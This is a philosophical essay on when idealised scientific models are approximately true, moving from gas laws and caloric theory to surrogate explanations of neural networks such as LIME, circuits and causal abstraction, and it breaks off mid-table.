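It isn't obvious how to score a model in which caloric warmed the water. If we treat caloric as a cause with a true strength of zero, the model is completely wrong about the main cause. If we translate "caloric" as "energy transferred as heat", the model is almost exactly right about the mixture. The facts are the same either way, so the verdict depends on the variables we choose, as in Miller's problem.

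It is fairer to test the model on variables that experimenters can set, such as the masses and temperatures of the water and the number of times the drill turns. By that test, the model is close to the truth about mixing but far from it about drilling. If Northcott is right to judge only particular models, we need not also judge caloric theory as a whole. But the theory is still wrong about what heat *is*, however well it predicts temperatures.

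Saatsi (2005) tries to identify what such theories get right without giving up realism. He studies the change from Augustin Fresnel's theory of light, which relied on an ether, to James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. Fresnel's formulas and Maxwell's theory both imply that the front surface of ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that falls straight onto it. Saatsi argues that realists should believe in the properties that made a theory successful. On his account, quite different underlying things could have these properties, so Fresnel could be right that light has them even though there is no ether.

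This is easier to apply with hindsight. Boyd notes, much as Woodward does, that the details of an approximation depend on the facts of each subject, and people must rely on their current theories for many of those facts. An eighteenth-century chemist listing the natural properties would probably have included caloric. More experiments on mixing water wouldn't have corrected him, because the two theories predict the same results, but experiments on the heat produced by drilling could have.

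## When can a false assumption be set aside as harmless?

Fresnel believed in an ether that doesn't exist, but he still derived the right formulas for reflected light, so the belief did no harm for that purpose. Modellers often make false assumptions on purpose and hope they will be equally harmless. A chemist who uses the ideal gas law assumes that molecules take up no room and don't attract each other, which is false of every gas. Many philosophers think she can still rely on the law, provided its false parts don't interfere with its true ones.

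### Removing false assumptions one at a time

In the 1970s the Polish philosophers Leszek Nowak and Władysław Krajewski developed a method called idealisation and concretisation. One first states a law's hidden assumptions as conditions, then drops them one by one and corrects the law each time. Niiniluoto (2018), in *Explanation by Idealized Theories*, illustrates it with the gas law. For one mole of gas, with pressure p, volume V, absolute temperature T and a constant R, the steps are:

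1. If a = 0 and b = 0, then p = RT/V
2. If b = 0, then p = RT/V − a/V²
3. p = RT/(V − b) − a/V²

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract each other, which lowers the pressure, and b measures the room they take up, which raises it. The last line is the van der Waals equation. With the usual textbook constants for carbon dioxide (a = 3.64 and b = 0.0427, in litres and bars), the three steps give these pressures at 350 kelvin, or 77°C:

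| Volume (litres) | Ideal gas (bars) | With attraction (bars) | With attraction and size (bars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.91 | 2.87 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 29.1 | 25.5 | 26.8 |
| 0.1 | 291 | −73 | 144 |

At a volume of 10 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure less than 1% above the van der Waals value. At 1 litre its pressure is about 9% too high, and at 0.1 litres it is twice the van der Waals value. Whether the same two assumptions are harmless therefore depends on the volume and on how much error the chemist can accept.

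The bottom row also shows that correcting one false assumption can make a prediction worse. The correction changes the predicted pressure from 291 to −73, which is worse because no gas has a negative pressure. The ideal gas law leaves out two effects that work against each other, so correcting for only one of them overshoots.

### Idealised laws as conditionals

Nowak treated the first two steps as ordinary logical conditionals, which, as in the weather example, are true whenever the "if" part is false. By this rule, "if molecules take up no room, the pressure is always 17 bars" is also true. Niiniluoto instead reads the steps as counterfactuals, claims about what the pressure would be if molecules had no size or attraction but the world were otherwise like ours. On this reading, the claim about 17 bars is false and the first step can be true.

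If the van der Waals equation is true for every value of a and b, both conditionals follow from it by setting the constants to zero. They are less truthlike than the full equation because they contain less information. The ideal gas law stated without its "if" clause is false of real gases, but Niiniluoto counts it as truthlike where it comes close enough to the van der Waals equation, such as at large volumes.

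Reading an idealised law as a conditional explains how it can be true, but a true conditional may still be a poor guide to a real gas. The second step may be exactly right about molecules with no size, but it gives a pressure of −73 bars when applied to a tenth of a litre of carbon dioxide, whose molecules do have size.

Niiniluoto therefore holds that an idealised theory can explain a fact only if the theory as a whole is truthlike and the fact follows from it at least approximately. His example is Kepler's third law, according to which the square of a planet's period divided by the cube of its average distance from the sun is the same for every planet. In Newton's theory, this ratio is 4π²/G(M + m), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of the sun and m the mass of the planet. Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass, so its ratio is about 0.1% lower than that of a very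 light planet. Newton's theory thus corrects Kepler's law and explains why it nearly holds.

### Corrections and irrelevant causes

Ernan McMullin defended such simplifications in an influential 1985 paper. He called them Galilean idealisations, after Galileo, who studied falling bodies as if there were no air resistance. Scientists simplify a problem until they can solve it, then add the complications back.

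One of his examples is Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom, which Luo and Chua (2026) discuss at length in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*. In Bohr's model, an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves. Bohr also ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to have a small effect. When Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity, the model predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, the splitting of what look like single lines into several very close ones.

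McMullin took such corrections as evidence for realism, and *Models, Idealisations, and Realism* (Saatsi 2015) quotes his reasoning. If a model only happened to fit the data, we would have no reason to expect that replacing a simplification with something truer would improve the fit. On his view, the correction works because the model already had the structure roughly right.

Bohr's model is an awkward example for this argument. Sommerfeld's correction worked, but electrons don't travel in orbits, and physicists gave up the model in the 1920s after repeated corrections failed to remove other disagreements with experiment. One successful correction is some evidence that the rest of a model is right, but not very strong evidence.

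Michael Strevens goes further than McMullin and argues that scientists often don't need to remove a false assumption. On his account, a cause makes a difference to a phenomenon if the correct causal model no longer entails the phenomenon once we remove that cause. A good idealised model describes these difference-makers correctly, and its false assumptions concern only factors that make no difference. For example, explanations of Boyle's law, which relates a gas's pressure to its volume, often assume that molecules never collide with each other. They do collide, but a gas at low pressure behaves as if they didn't. For Strevens, the false assumption is a way of telling the reader that collisions don't matter.

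Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober proposed a simpler criterion in 2002. They call an idealisation harmless if correcting it wouldn't make much difference to the predicted effect. One can check this without first working out which causes matter.

### Models that are distorted throughout

Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, calls all this the standard view and argues that it fails for many models scientists use to explain things. The view assumes that a model has an accurate part, about the causes that matter, and a distorted part, about everything else. According to *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, it also assumes that the relevant causes in the real system make separate contributions, which the example of genes and environment showed they often don't.

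Rice's example from biology is a model of eiders, ducks that winter in the Arctic and dive for mussels. They gain most from diving in the middle of their foraging period, when the current is slack, yet they often dive most at the start and end. Heath and colleagues explained this in 2010 with a model that divides a 372-minute tidal cycle into single minutes. In each minute a bird can rest on the water, dive or climb onto the ice. What it gains or loses depends on the current, and the model tracks the bird's energy reserves and how full its stomach is.

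The researchers calculated which series of choices would gain the most energy over the whole cycle. The result matched the real birds' behaviour better than two simpler models, one based only on the time available and the other only on the net energy gained from diving. The odd timing seems to be a compromise between the net energy from each dive, the time it takes to digest mussels and the rhythm of the tides.

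Biologists make many false assumptions, however, to conclude that natural selection produced this behaviour. Models of this kind typically treat the population as infinite, offspring as perfect copies of a parent and selection pressures as constant, and they use energy as a measure of reproductive success. Rice points out that these assumptions distort natural selection itself, the cause that is supposed to explain the behaviour. Biologists can't remove them, because the mathematics depends on them. Assuming an infinite population, for instance, lets biologists ignore chance and calculate exactly where selection will lead. Rice concludes that we should treat the whole model as a distortion, not as a true account with a few false additions.

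The eiders may not be the best support for this conclusion. Heath and colleagues' calculation of the best diving schedule uses tides, mussels and stomachs, but not population size. Population size matters for a later step, which infers that the birds have evolved a schedule because it is the best one. The model can therefore be separated into parts to some extent, even if the evolutionary step is as thoroughly distorted as Rice says.

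We can also find out how much harm it does to assume an infinite population by comparing the results with those for finite ones. Suppose a gene has two variants, equally common and equally good for survival. In an infinite population, each variant's share stays at exactly 50%. In the standard textbook model of inheritance, chance typically moves that share by about half a percentage point per generation in a population of 5,000, and by about five points in a population of 50. Over a few generations, it does little harm to treat a population of 5,000 as infinite, but a population of 50 is too small. If the question is whether both variants will last for ever, the assumption is harmful at any size, because without new mutations one variant eventually disappears by chance from every finite population.

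### Universality

If a model has no accurate part to rely on, we need another reason to trust it. Rice suggests universality, the fact that physically very different systems often behave alike on a large scale. For example, the average of many independent random quantities nearly always follows a bell curve, whatever the quantities are.

He also describes meltwater ponds on Arctic sea ice. Hohenegger and colleagues found in 2012 that small ponds have simple outlines, which quickly become very convoluted once a pond covers more than about 100 square metres. Quadrupling the area roughly doubles the perimeter among small ponds but nearly quadruples it among large ones. Physicists know of similar transitions in quite different materials, so the researchers could borrow mathematics that treats a patchy surface as if it were uniform.

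Systems with the same large-scale behaviour belong to the same universality class, whatever their physical details. Rice argues that a model in the same class as its target can explain this behaviour even if it misdescribes all of the target's physical details.

First, though, someone has to show that the model and the target belong to the same class. For some fluids and magnets, physicists can do this with renormalisation, a technique that removes small-scale detail step by step to find which details stop mattering. Without such a demonstration, saying that they share a class adds little to the observation that they behave alike, especially since Rice allows a class to contain just one model and one real system.

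A successful demonstration shows that the distorted details make no difference to the behaviour, which is close to what Strevens wanted. Unlike Strevens, Rice doesn't also require the model to describe correctly whatever does make a difference, but it is unclear how far he can do without this. According to Niiniluoto, Marc Lange objected that the explanations in an earlier paper by Robert Batterman and Rice also rely on features that the model and the target share.

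### Infinities that seem indispensable

Batterman argues that some idealisations can't be removed even in principle. When water boils in an open pan, its density changes abruptly at a certain temperature. Physicists represent this with a function that has a singularity, such as a jump or a kink. But when they derive the function from the behaviour of the molecules, it is smooth for any finite number of molecules and has a singularity only if the number is infinite. No pan contains infinitely many molecules, so the explanation of boiling seems to need a false assumption.

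The function tanh(Nx) behaves similarly to boiling, though it is not a theory of boiling. Here x represents the distance from the boiling point and N the number of molecules. The function is close to −1 when x is well below zero and close to 1 when x is well above it. Going from −0.99 to 0.99 requires x to change by about 0.53 if N is 10, but by only about 5 × 10⁻²³ if N is 10²³. The function jumps only when N is infinite, but no thermometer could distinguish that jump from the change at N = 10²³.

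If we want to explain the sudden change observed in the pan, the assumption of infinitely many molecules therefore looks like a convenience. Luo and Chua cite work by John Norton and others to show that a large but finite number is enough to explain it. They also cite John Earman's principle that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when we remove the idealisations. By that principle, the very steep change is genuine but the perfect jump isn't.

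Saatsi adds that the laws governing the molecules may entail the right result for a finite number of them, even if nobody can do the calculation. Rice could answer that physicists needed the infinite limit to find out which details matter, but even if they did, it doesn't follow that those details matter only in an infinite system.

Niiniluoto discusses a more ordinary case, a pendulum with air resistance proportional to the square of its speed. This resistance is easy to add to the equation, but according to Andrew Wayne, nobody can then solve the equation exactly or with the usual approximations. Niiniluoto replies that the addition may still have brought the model closer to the truth. Physicists may then go back to the simpler equation because they can solve it. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that leaving out the resistance is harmless.

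### Falsehoods that help

Catherine Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, thinks such assumptions are more than harmless. She calls effective models felicitous falsehoods because their inaccuracies help people see things that a fully accurate description would hide. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, likewise argues that idealisations aid understanding because they are false.

Elgin gives the example of a dripping tap. Just before a drop breaks off, it hangs from a thread of water that is much longer than it is wide. Physicists treat the thread as a line and ignore gravity, which turns very difficult equations into ones they can solve. The solution shows why different liquids all have the same shape at the breaking point. Elgin argues that even if someone could do the full calculation for each liquid, details such as the size of the nozzle would obscure the common shape.

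She explains in the same way why scientists keep the ideal gas law when they have the virial equation,

pV/RT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

which they can make as precise as they like by adding terms. In a thin gas the extra terms contribute almost nothing, and including them would wrongly suggest that they matter.

This is a good argument for keeping simple models, but it doesn't identify which falsehoods are safe. Elgin needs an answer to that as much as Strevens does. She herself says that the success of the ideal gas law shows only that attraction between molecules is negligible at the precision required. The physicists' picture of the thread likewise works only close to the breaking point. It would be wrong to ignore gravity when calculating how fast the drop falls afterwards.

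### True information from a false model

Saatsi thinks a model can be right about what matters even if no particular statement in it is true. Suppose the target is a network of six points, each linked to three others, while the model shows only four points, each linked to the other three. The model has the wrong number of points and the wrong links. But suppose the laws of nature make any network with fewer than eight points behave in a certain way if every point has three links. The model then predicts this behaviour correctly, because it entails the less specific truth that every point has three links. Only three networks with fewer than eight points meet this condition, one with four points and two with six, and a model showing any of them would make the same prediction.

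Saatsi calls such a model inferentially veridical, meaning that true conclusions follow from it even if it doesn't state them. This answers part of Rice's objection. The relevant truth concerns the pattern of links as a whole, so nobody could find it by cutting a correct piece out of the model.

This may make success too easy, because every false claim entails some truth. "Napoleon won at Waterloo", for example, entails that he either won or lost. Saatsi therefore requires that the prediction follow from the less specific truth together with the correct laws of nature. Ptolemy's model of the planets predicted their positions well, but Saatsi says that it fails this test. The restriction is sensible, but it means that we have to know the laws before we can say why a model succeeded.

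Spagnesi, in *Truth, Understanding, and Normativity in Scientific Models*, surveys several related views that scientists use false models to derive true information. He argues that this information should be about what depends on what, such as how a real gas's pressure depends on its volume. He adds that this isn't enough, because an astrological model might produce true explanations by luck. Scientists must also, he argues, use the model as a standard and systematically compare real things with it, as chemists do when they study how real gases deviate from the ideal one.

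Another way to test the astrologer's explanation of someone's behaviour is to change the horoscope, for example by moving Mars. If the explanation changes although nothing about the person has, then the original explanation depended on a false assumption and was right by accident.

### More than one way to remove an idealisation

Comparing a model with the complete truth would show whether its assumptions are harmless, but nobody knows the complete truth. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, add that removing idealisations is not simply a matter of reversing earlier steps, since scientists rarely start with a full description and then simplify it. Luo and Chua accept both points but argue that comparing a model with something more realistic is enough, and that physicists do this in several ways.

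If a false assumption corresponds to a number in an equation, as with a and b for gases, physicists can change the number. Sometimes there is no such number. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and implied a singularity inside, where the curvature of space and time becomes infinite. Many physicists suspected that the singularity was only a result of the symmetry, but the equations were too difficult for them to relax that assumption gradually. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used other methods to prove that singularities occur under much more general conditions. Their theorems define a singularity differently, as a place where paths through space and time come to an end, so they support the older models only if the two definitions describe nearly the same thing, as Luo and Chua think they do.

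Physicists can also refine a model and see whether it gets closer to measurements. In the eighteenth century, Newton's law of gravity seemed to account for only half the rate at which the moon's orbit slowly turns. Alexis Clairaut found that the error was in the calculation, which had kept only the first-order terms of an approximation. The second-order terms accounted for the other half.

Luo and Chua's evidence is weaker for the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists also use to study fluids. One test concerned δ, a number that describes how pressure varies with volume near the point where the difference between liquid and gas disappears. In 1964 the Ising model gave a δ of about 5.2 and older theories gave 3, while experiments suggested about 4.2. The model's error of 1.0 was only slightly smaller than the older theories' error of 1.2, though Luo and Chua count this result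 in the model's favour. Their better evidence is that the model and the experiments agreed more closely as physicists refined both.

### Changing the assumption to see what moves

The most direct way to find out whether a false assumption is harmless is to vary it and see whether the result changes. Similarly, the biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if several models make different assumptions and still lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model. Aki Lehtinen and Jaakko Kuorikoski apply this to economics, where many models assume that people are self-interested. They argue that the assumption isn't important to an explanation if another assumption about behaviour gives the same result.

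The ideal gas law implies that halving a gas's volume at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. In the van der Waals equation, for one mole of carbon dioxide at 350 kelvin, halving the volume from 10 litres to 5 multiplies the pressure by 1.98, but halving it from 0.2 litres to 0.1 multiplies it by only 1.53. Anyone who can accept an error of 1% may ignore the molecules' size and attraction in the first case but not in the second.

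The alternatives to a false assumption have to include more realistic ones, not just other false ones. All pendulum models that replace sin θ with θ give a period that doesn't depend on amplitude, whatever the bob's weight or the rod's length, because they all contain the same false assumption.

It also helps to change assumptions together, not only one at a time. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract each other. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions, but when one mole of carbon dioxide at 350 kelvin occupies about 0.065 litres, the corrections cancel and both equations give 449 bars. Correcting either assumption alone would change the pressure by 866 bars. The pair of assumptions is therefore harmless for that prediction, but not for predicting what happens when the volume changes, because the corrections then no longer cancel.

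Even a tiny change in an assumption can change the result. Physicists often set the cosmological constant, which is linked to the accelerating expansion of the universe, to zero. Luo and Chua point out that as a positive constant shrinks towards zero, the energy doesn't smoothly approach the value it has at zero. So for questions about energy, the true value being very small isn't enough to justify using zero.

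The test gives no answer when nobody can work out what a more realistic assumption would imply.

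## What does a surrogate model claim about a neural network?

A neural network is in one respect easier to test than a gas, because anyone with a copy can change an input and calculate exactly what follows. But nobody could follow the whole calculation. A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes on a signal that depends on the total. No programmer chooses the weights, which are adjusted during training when the network makes mistakes on its examples. Some networks have hundreds of billions of connections, according to *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022), and a network's developers may know every weight without knowing why it refused someone a loan. Researchers therefore build surrogate models, which are simpler models that stand in for a network and explain it.

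Suppose a bank uses a network to score loan applications. However the weights compute it, the score always equals 10 points, plus 20 if the applicant's salary is above £30,000, minus 2 for each £1,000 of debt. The bank lends to anyone who scores zero or more. The network also receives each applicant's address, but the address never affects the score.

An analyst fits a simple formula to the bank's records. It takes off the same 2 points for debt, but it leaves out salary and adds 20 points for living in the north of the city. So far, every applicant from the north has earned more than £30,000 and nobody from the south has, so the formula gives every past applicant the right score. The last two rows of this table describe people who haven't applied yet:

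| Home | Salary | Debt | Network's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | £40,000 | £10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| South | £25,000 | £10,000 | −10 | −10 |
| South | £40,000 | £10,000 | 10 | −10 |
| North | £25,000 | £10,000 | −10 | 10 |

The formula is right about how debt affects the score but wrong about the effect of address. The analyst's claim is exactly true if she offers the formula only as a summary of past scores, but false if she says it shows how someone's score would change if they moved house.

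### Surrogates of behaviour

The analyst's formula describes only the network's inputs and outputs, and so does a decision tree, which is a nested series of yes/no questions. The bank's network lends to everyone who owes £5,000 or less, refuses everyone who owes more than £15,000, and lends to those in between only if they earn more than £30,000. A tree with three questions therefore reproduces all its decisions, whatever the network computes internally.

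Other surrogates cover only a small range of inputs. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, starts from a single decision. It makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. LIME can change salary and address separately, so it can avoid the analyst's mistake of confusing them. But if it changes a £40,000 salary by no more than £5,000 either way, no copy falls below £30,000. The formula will then show no effect of salary, which is correct for changes that small but wrong for a drop below £30,000.

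*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) proposes a strict standard for surrogates of this kind. It borrows from constructive empiricism, the view that a scientific theory must fit everything people observe but need not be true of what they can't observe. A surrogate must match the network in every case observed so far, but its makers guarantee nothing about other cases. The analyst's formula meets this standard until a well-paid southerner applies and the formula's prediction differs from the network's.

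### Surrogates of mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the steps between a neural network's input and output. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists their working assumptions. They assume that the network's activations, the signals its units produce, encode the variables it computes with. They also assume that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits carry out algorithms that people can understand to some degree.

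*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation, made up of some of its components or internal variables and the connections that carry information between them. In the bank's network, a circuit might consist of the few units that compare the salary with £30,000 and add up the debt. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that finding a circuit's components is a separate task from working out what each one does, so a researcher could pick the right units and still misunderstand them.

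Researchers can also write down a small structural causal model and match its variables to activations in the network. The different surrogates commit their makers to different claims:

| Surrogate | Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Local linear formula | Near this case, each input changes the output by about this much | A small change in an input has a clearly different effect |
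| Decision tree fitted to outputs | Over a stated range, the network gives the same answers as the tree | Some case in that range gets a different answer |
| Circuit | These components produce the behaviour and the rest hardly matter | Changing the other components changes the behaviour |
| High-level causal model | These activations play the roles of the model's variables | Changing an activation has a different effect from changing its variable |

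A surrogate can satisfy the second row and fail the fourth. Suppose a causal model gives every score correctly and has a variable for "earns more than £30,000", worth 20 points, which a researcher matches to one unit in the network. If that unit adds only 10 of the points and a second unit adds the other 10, switching off the matched unit lowers a well-paid applicant's score by 10, not by the 20 that the model predicts.

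Causal abstraction, the formal theory of such matches, requires the two to correspond exactly, so this model fails. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that this strict requirement makes it hard to reason about partial or imperfect explanations. Yet this model is surely closer to the truth than one that matches the same variable to a unit that does nothing.

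### The network and the world

The bank's network is itself a model of which borrowers repay. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, separates how a surrogate simplifies a network from how the network simplifies the world. A surrogate is sometimes useful because it accurately describes a network that is wrong about the world. Fleisher gives the example of a network that reliably distinguished wolves from huskies in the pictures it was given. LIME showed that the network was relying on snow in the background, which would not have helped it identify a wolf on grass.

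The two targets are easier to confuse when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Statisticians study fitted models to understand both the models and the world, according to Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from learning machines*, and many scientists now hope to learn about nature by explaining accurate networks. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this needs more than an accurate network and a faithful explanation. A network is accurate if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the network. Neither check covers how the world produces the outcomes, so improving accuracy or faithfulness doesn't fill that gap.

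Their first example is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, pointed to some features unrelated to the disease, including the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps were right about the networks, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. But the markers predicted the disease only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance.

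Testing at more hospitals doesn't always reveal such a mistake. Suppose radiographers at all of them position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on posture and one that relies on the lungs would then make the same predictions for every patient, much as altitude and dirty water both predicted cholera in London. To tell the two networks apart, researchers could edit an image to show disease in a normally positioned patient, or find a ward where staff position everyone alike. Either way, they would need to know something about the disease or the patients that they couldn't learn from the network's accuracy or the explanation's faithfulness.

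Oh and Jin's last case is a network that gives the correct output for every possible input. Its calculations might still differ from the process that produces the outcomes in nature. For instance, it might predict the temperature of mixed water using the same calculations as caloric theory. A faithful explanation of the network would then describe something that behaves like caloric.

This case seems to prove less than the others if "every input" includes the results of interventions, because a network that got all of those right would meet much of Woodward's standard for an explanation.

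Researchers can also build causal knowledge into a network from the start. Oh and Jin reply that this knowledge comes from the researchers, not from the explanation. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, if other theory or evidence supports those hypotheses or experiments can test them. The same limits apply to circuits, which they regard as more detailed descriptions of the network.

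Sullivan argues elsewhere that a network can help people understand the world without resembling it, as very simple scientific models do. Oh and Jin accept this but point out that the link to the world then has to come from outside the network, for example from a well-confirmed theory.

### Surrogates as scientific models

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare most surrogates to scientific models such as Newton's physics, which is reliable only within limits. They borrow three terms from the philosopher Mary Hesse. A positive analogy is a property that the model is known to share with its target, a negative analogy is one it is known not to share, and a neutral analogy is one it may or may not share.

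Debt is a positive analogy between the analyst's formula and the network, if she has checked it. Address is a neutral analogy until someone tests it by changing an applicant's address, and a negative one afterwards. These labels let her keep the part about debt while she investigates the rest. But the labels depend on what people know, and the formula was wrong about address even before anyone tested it.

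Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that surrogates are useful to experts who know where the models are inaccurate, but may mislead everyone else. An applicant who received only the formula couldn't tell which term to trust. They also show that a surrogate's results depend on the choice of contrast. If a method tests an image by turning parts of it grey, pixels that were already grey appear to have no effect. If it blurs the image, only fine texture appears to matter.

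Some researchers would rather give people an altered version of their case and the network's exact output for it, such as "with a salary of £31,000 you would have got the loan". This doesn't require approximating the network, but the applicant may not care about the particular case chosen.

### Must explanations be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people making such decisions should use models they can understand without a separate explanation. A completely faithful explanation of a network could replace it, she says, so if people still need the network, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust the explanation or the network.

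The first step of this argument works well for the bank. The tree with three questions makes all the same decisions as the network, so the bank doesn't need the network. The second step is weaker, because the bank can run the network and the surrogate on any applicant and see whether they agree. But agreement isn't enough, since the analyst's formula agrees with the network about every past applicant and yet would attribute a well-paid northerner's loan to her address.

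Rudin makes this point with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether people will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the model depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that includes race could match the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never uses race.

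She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. On that reading, the analyst's formula contains no error, because northerners have scored higher. Someone who wants to know which parts of the city get loans may care about this pattern even though address didn't cause it.

Rudin's remedy is attractive where simple models are accurate enough. She reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. But according to Fleisher, many developers think networks are significantly more accurate at tasks such as translation and image recognition. Rudin thinks some forms of interpretability are possible for images too.

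### Surrogates as idealisations

Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the network and sometimes disagree with it. He argues that this does not mean they provide little understanding, because the ideal gas law also misdescribes its target and makes some wrong predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare surrogates with scientific models but draw the opposite conclusion.

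Fleisher argues that idealisations make a model simple enough to understand, show which factors make no difference, and suppress some causes so that people can focus on others. LIME does all of this by using a linear formula, setting unimportant inputs to zero and concentrating on small changes. His argument can therefore justify the LIME surrogate that gave salary no importance, because small changes are often the ones that applicants can make. The justification would be weak if the applicant were about to lose half her salary, which is a large change.

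Fleisher's argument doesn't excuse the analyst's formula. The formula omits salary, which implies that salary is irrelevant when it is often decisive, and it treats address as a cause when it isn't one. Fleisher can accept this, because he requires an explanation to contain information about real causal patterns, and the formula contains such information about debt but not about salary or address. He has a good answer to the claim that surrogates can't explain networks, but we still have to test a particular surrogate against the network to know whether it does.

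### When does an idealisation deceive?

Sullivan compares the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computing, the institute limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute had to drop the simplification. Sullivan wants a way to tell which of these two kinds of falsehood a surrogate contains. She tries out Strevens's standard, which allows a model to distort only what makes no difference.

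One of her rules, "map", requires the surrogate to give the same output as the network for every input. The analyst's formula satisfies it for all past applicants but not for all possible ones. Another rule, "elimination", requires the network's decision to stay the same without the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. The formula treats salary as irrelevant. If the bank replaces the well-paid northerner's £40,000 with £25,000, her score falls from 10 to −10 and she loses the loan, so the formula fails. If she owed only £3,000, she would get the loan either way and the formula would pass.

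Elimination can reveal that the surrogate wrongly omits salary, but not that its address term is false, because the test removes only inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. If a formula treated salary, debt and address as important, there would be nothing to remove and it would pass automatically. To check the address term, the bank has to change the address alone and see whether the score moves.

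Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, risk distorting things that do make a difference. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the network only about 85% of the time. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly, but other researchers had made both methods hide the most important input.

She considers using several surrogates together as one remedy. If LIME points to salary and the analyst's formula points to address, the bank at least knows it has something to check. But someone must decide how to weigh conflicting surrogates, and several explanations at once may confuse an applicant. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that bad explanations can lead people to follow a wrong output or distrust a good one.

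Sullivan adds that even a surrogate that is right about the network can mislead people about what to do. Suppose a southerner who earns £25,000 and owes £10,000 learns, correctly, that a higher salary would have got her the loan. She borrows another £10,000 to move to a city where she can earn £40,000. Her higher salary adds 20 points to her score, but her new debt takes 20 away, so the bank refuses her again. She needed to know how salary and debt were connected in her own life, as well as how the network scored them.

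## How is a surrogate's distance from the network measured?

A bank can check a surrogate of its network far more thoroughly than anyone in 1849 could check the altitude model of cholera, because the bank can rerun its network with any part changed, while nobody could rerun the epidemic with clean water.

Researchers use this by treating the network as a structural causal model. The variables are the inputs, the activations and the output. The equations are the calculations the network already performs, so researchers don't have to estimate them. They also fix an input distribution, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs. For the bank, this might be last year's applicants. To intervene on a unit, they overwrite its activation with a chosen value and let the later layers calculate as usual. A computer can then work out a definite answer to every what-if question about the network's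 parts.

A network allows far more what-if questions than anyone could ask, so someone has to decide which ones a surrogate should get right.

### Queries, surrogates and discrepancies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general scheme for such decisions. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans seemed to find emotional responses in a dead fish.) A researcher has to choose three things. The query distribution, μ, is the set of questions put to the surrogate, with a weight for each. The class of admissible surrogates, ℰ, might contain all decision trees with three questions, or all circuits in the network. The discrepancy, D, measures how far a surrogate's answer is from the true one. The error of a surrogate e is then its average discrepancy, with queries q drawn from μ:

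L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

An error of 0 means that the surrogate answers every query with any weight correctly.

Philosophers had already argued about each of these choices. μ is the target of approximation and its weights. Models 4 and 5 stopped being tied when the case with both causes absent became rare, which changed only μ. D is the measure of distance, so choosing it includes the old choice between adding up the gaps and looking only at the largest. Choosing ℰ means deciding in advance which idealisations to accept, as Vassend's storm researchers did when they considered only straight lines. If even the best surrogate in ℰ has a large error, the class is too narrow. For example, no formula linear in salary can reproduce the jump in the bank's scores at £30,000.

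The scheme also avoids part of Miller's problem with "Minnesotan" weather. Because μ weights queries rather than variables, translating a surrogate into a new vocabulary doesn't change its error if the queries stay the same, though people may still disagree about the queries.

According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding the best surrogate becomes an "objective inference problem" once someone has fixed μ, ℰ and D. Northcott made much the same point about causal strength once someone has chosen a contrast. The paper acknowledges that researchers could choose all three to favour an explanation they already like, and recommends that they report their choices. Reporting helps, but it doesn't show whether they chose before or after seeing the results.

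### A network with two pathways

Suppose a network outputs 1 if pathway P or pathway Q is active, and 0 otherwise. Both are active on the input in question. Researchers can ablate (switch off) a pathway. The four queries have equal weight, and D is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so a surrogate's score, 1 − L, is the share of queries it answers correctly. The surrogates "P alone" and "Q alone" each make the output depend only on the named pathway. The last column adds a surrogate that always outputs 1.

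| Query | Network | "P alone" | "Q alone" | "P or Q" | "Always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
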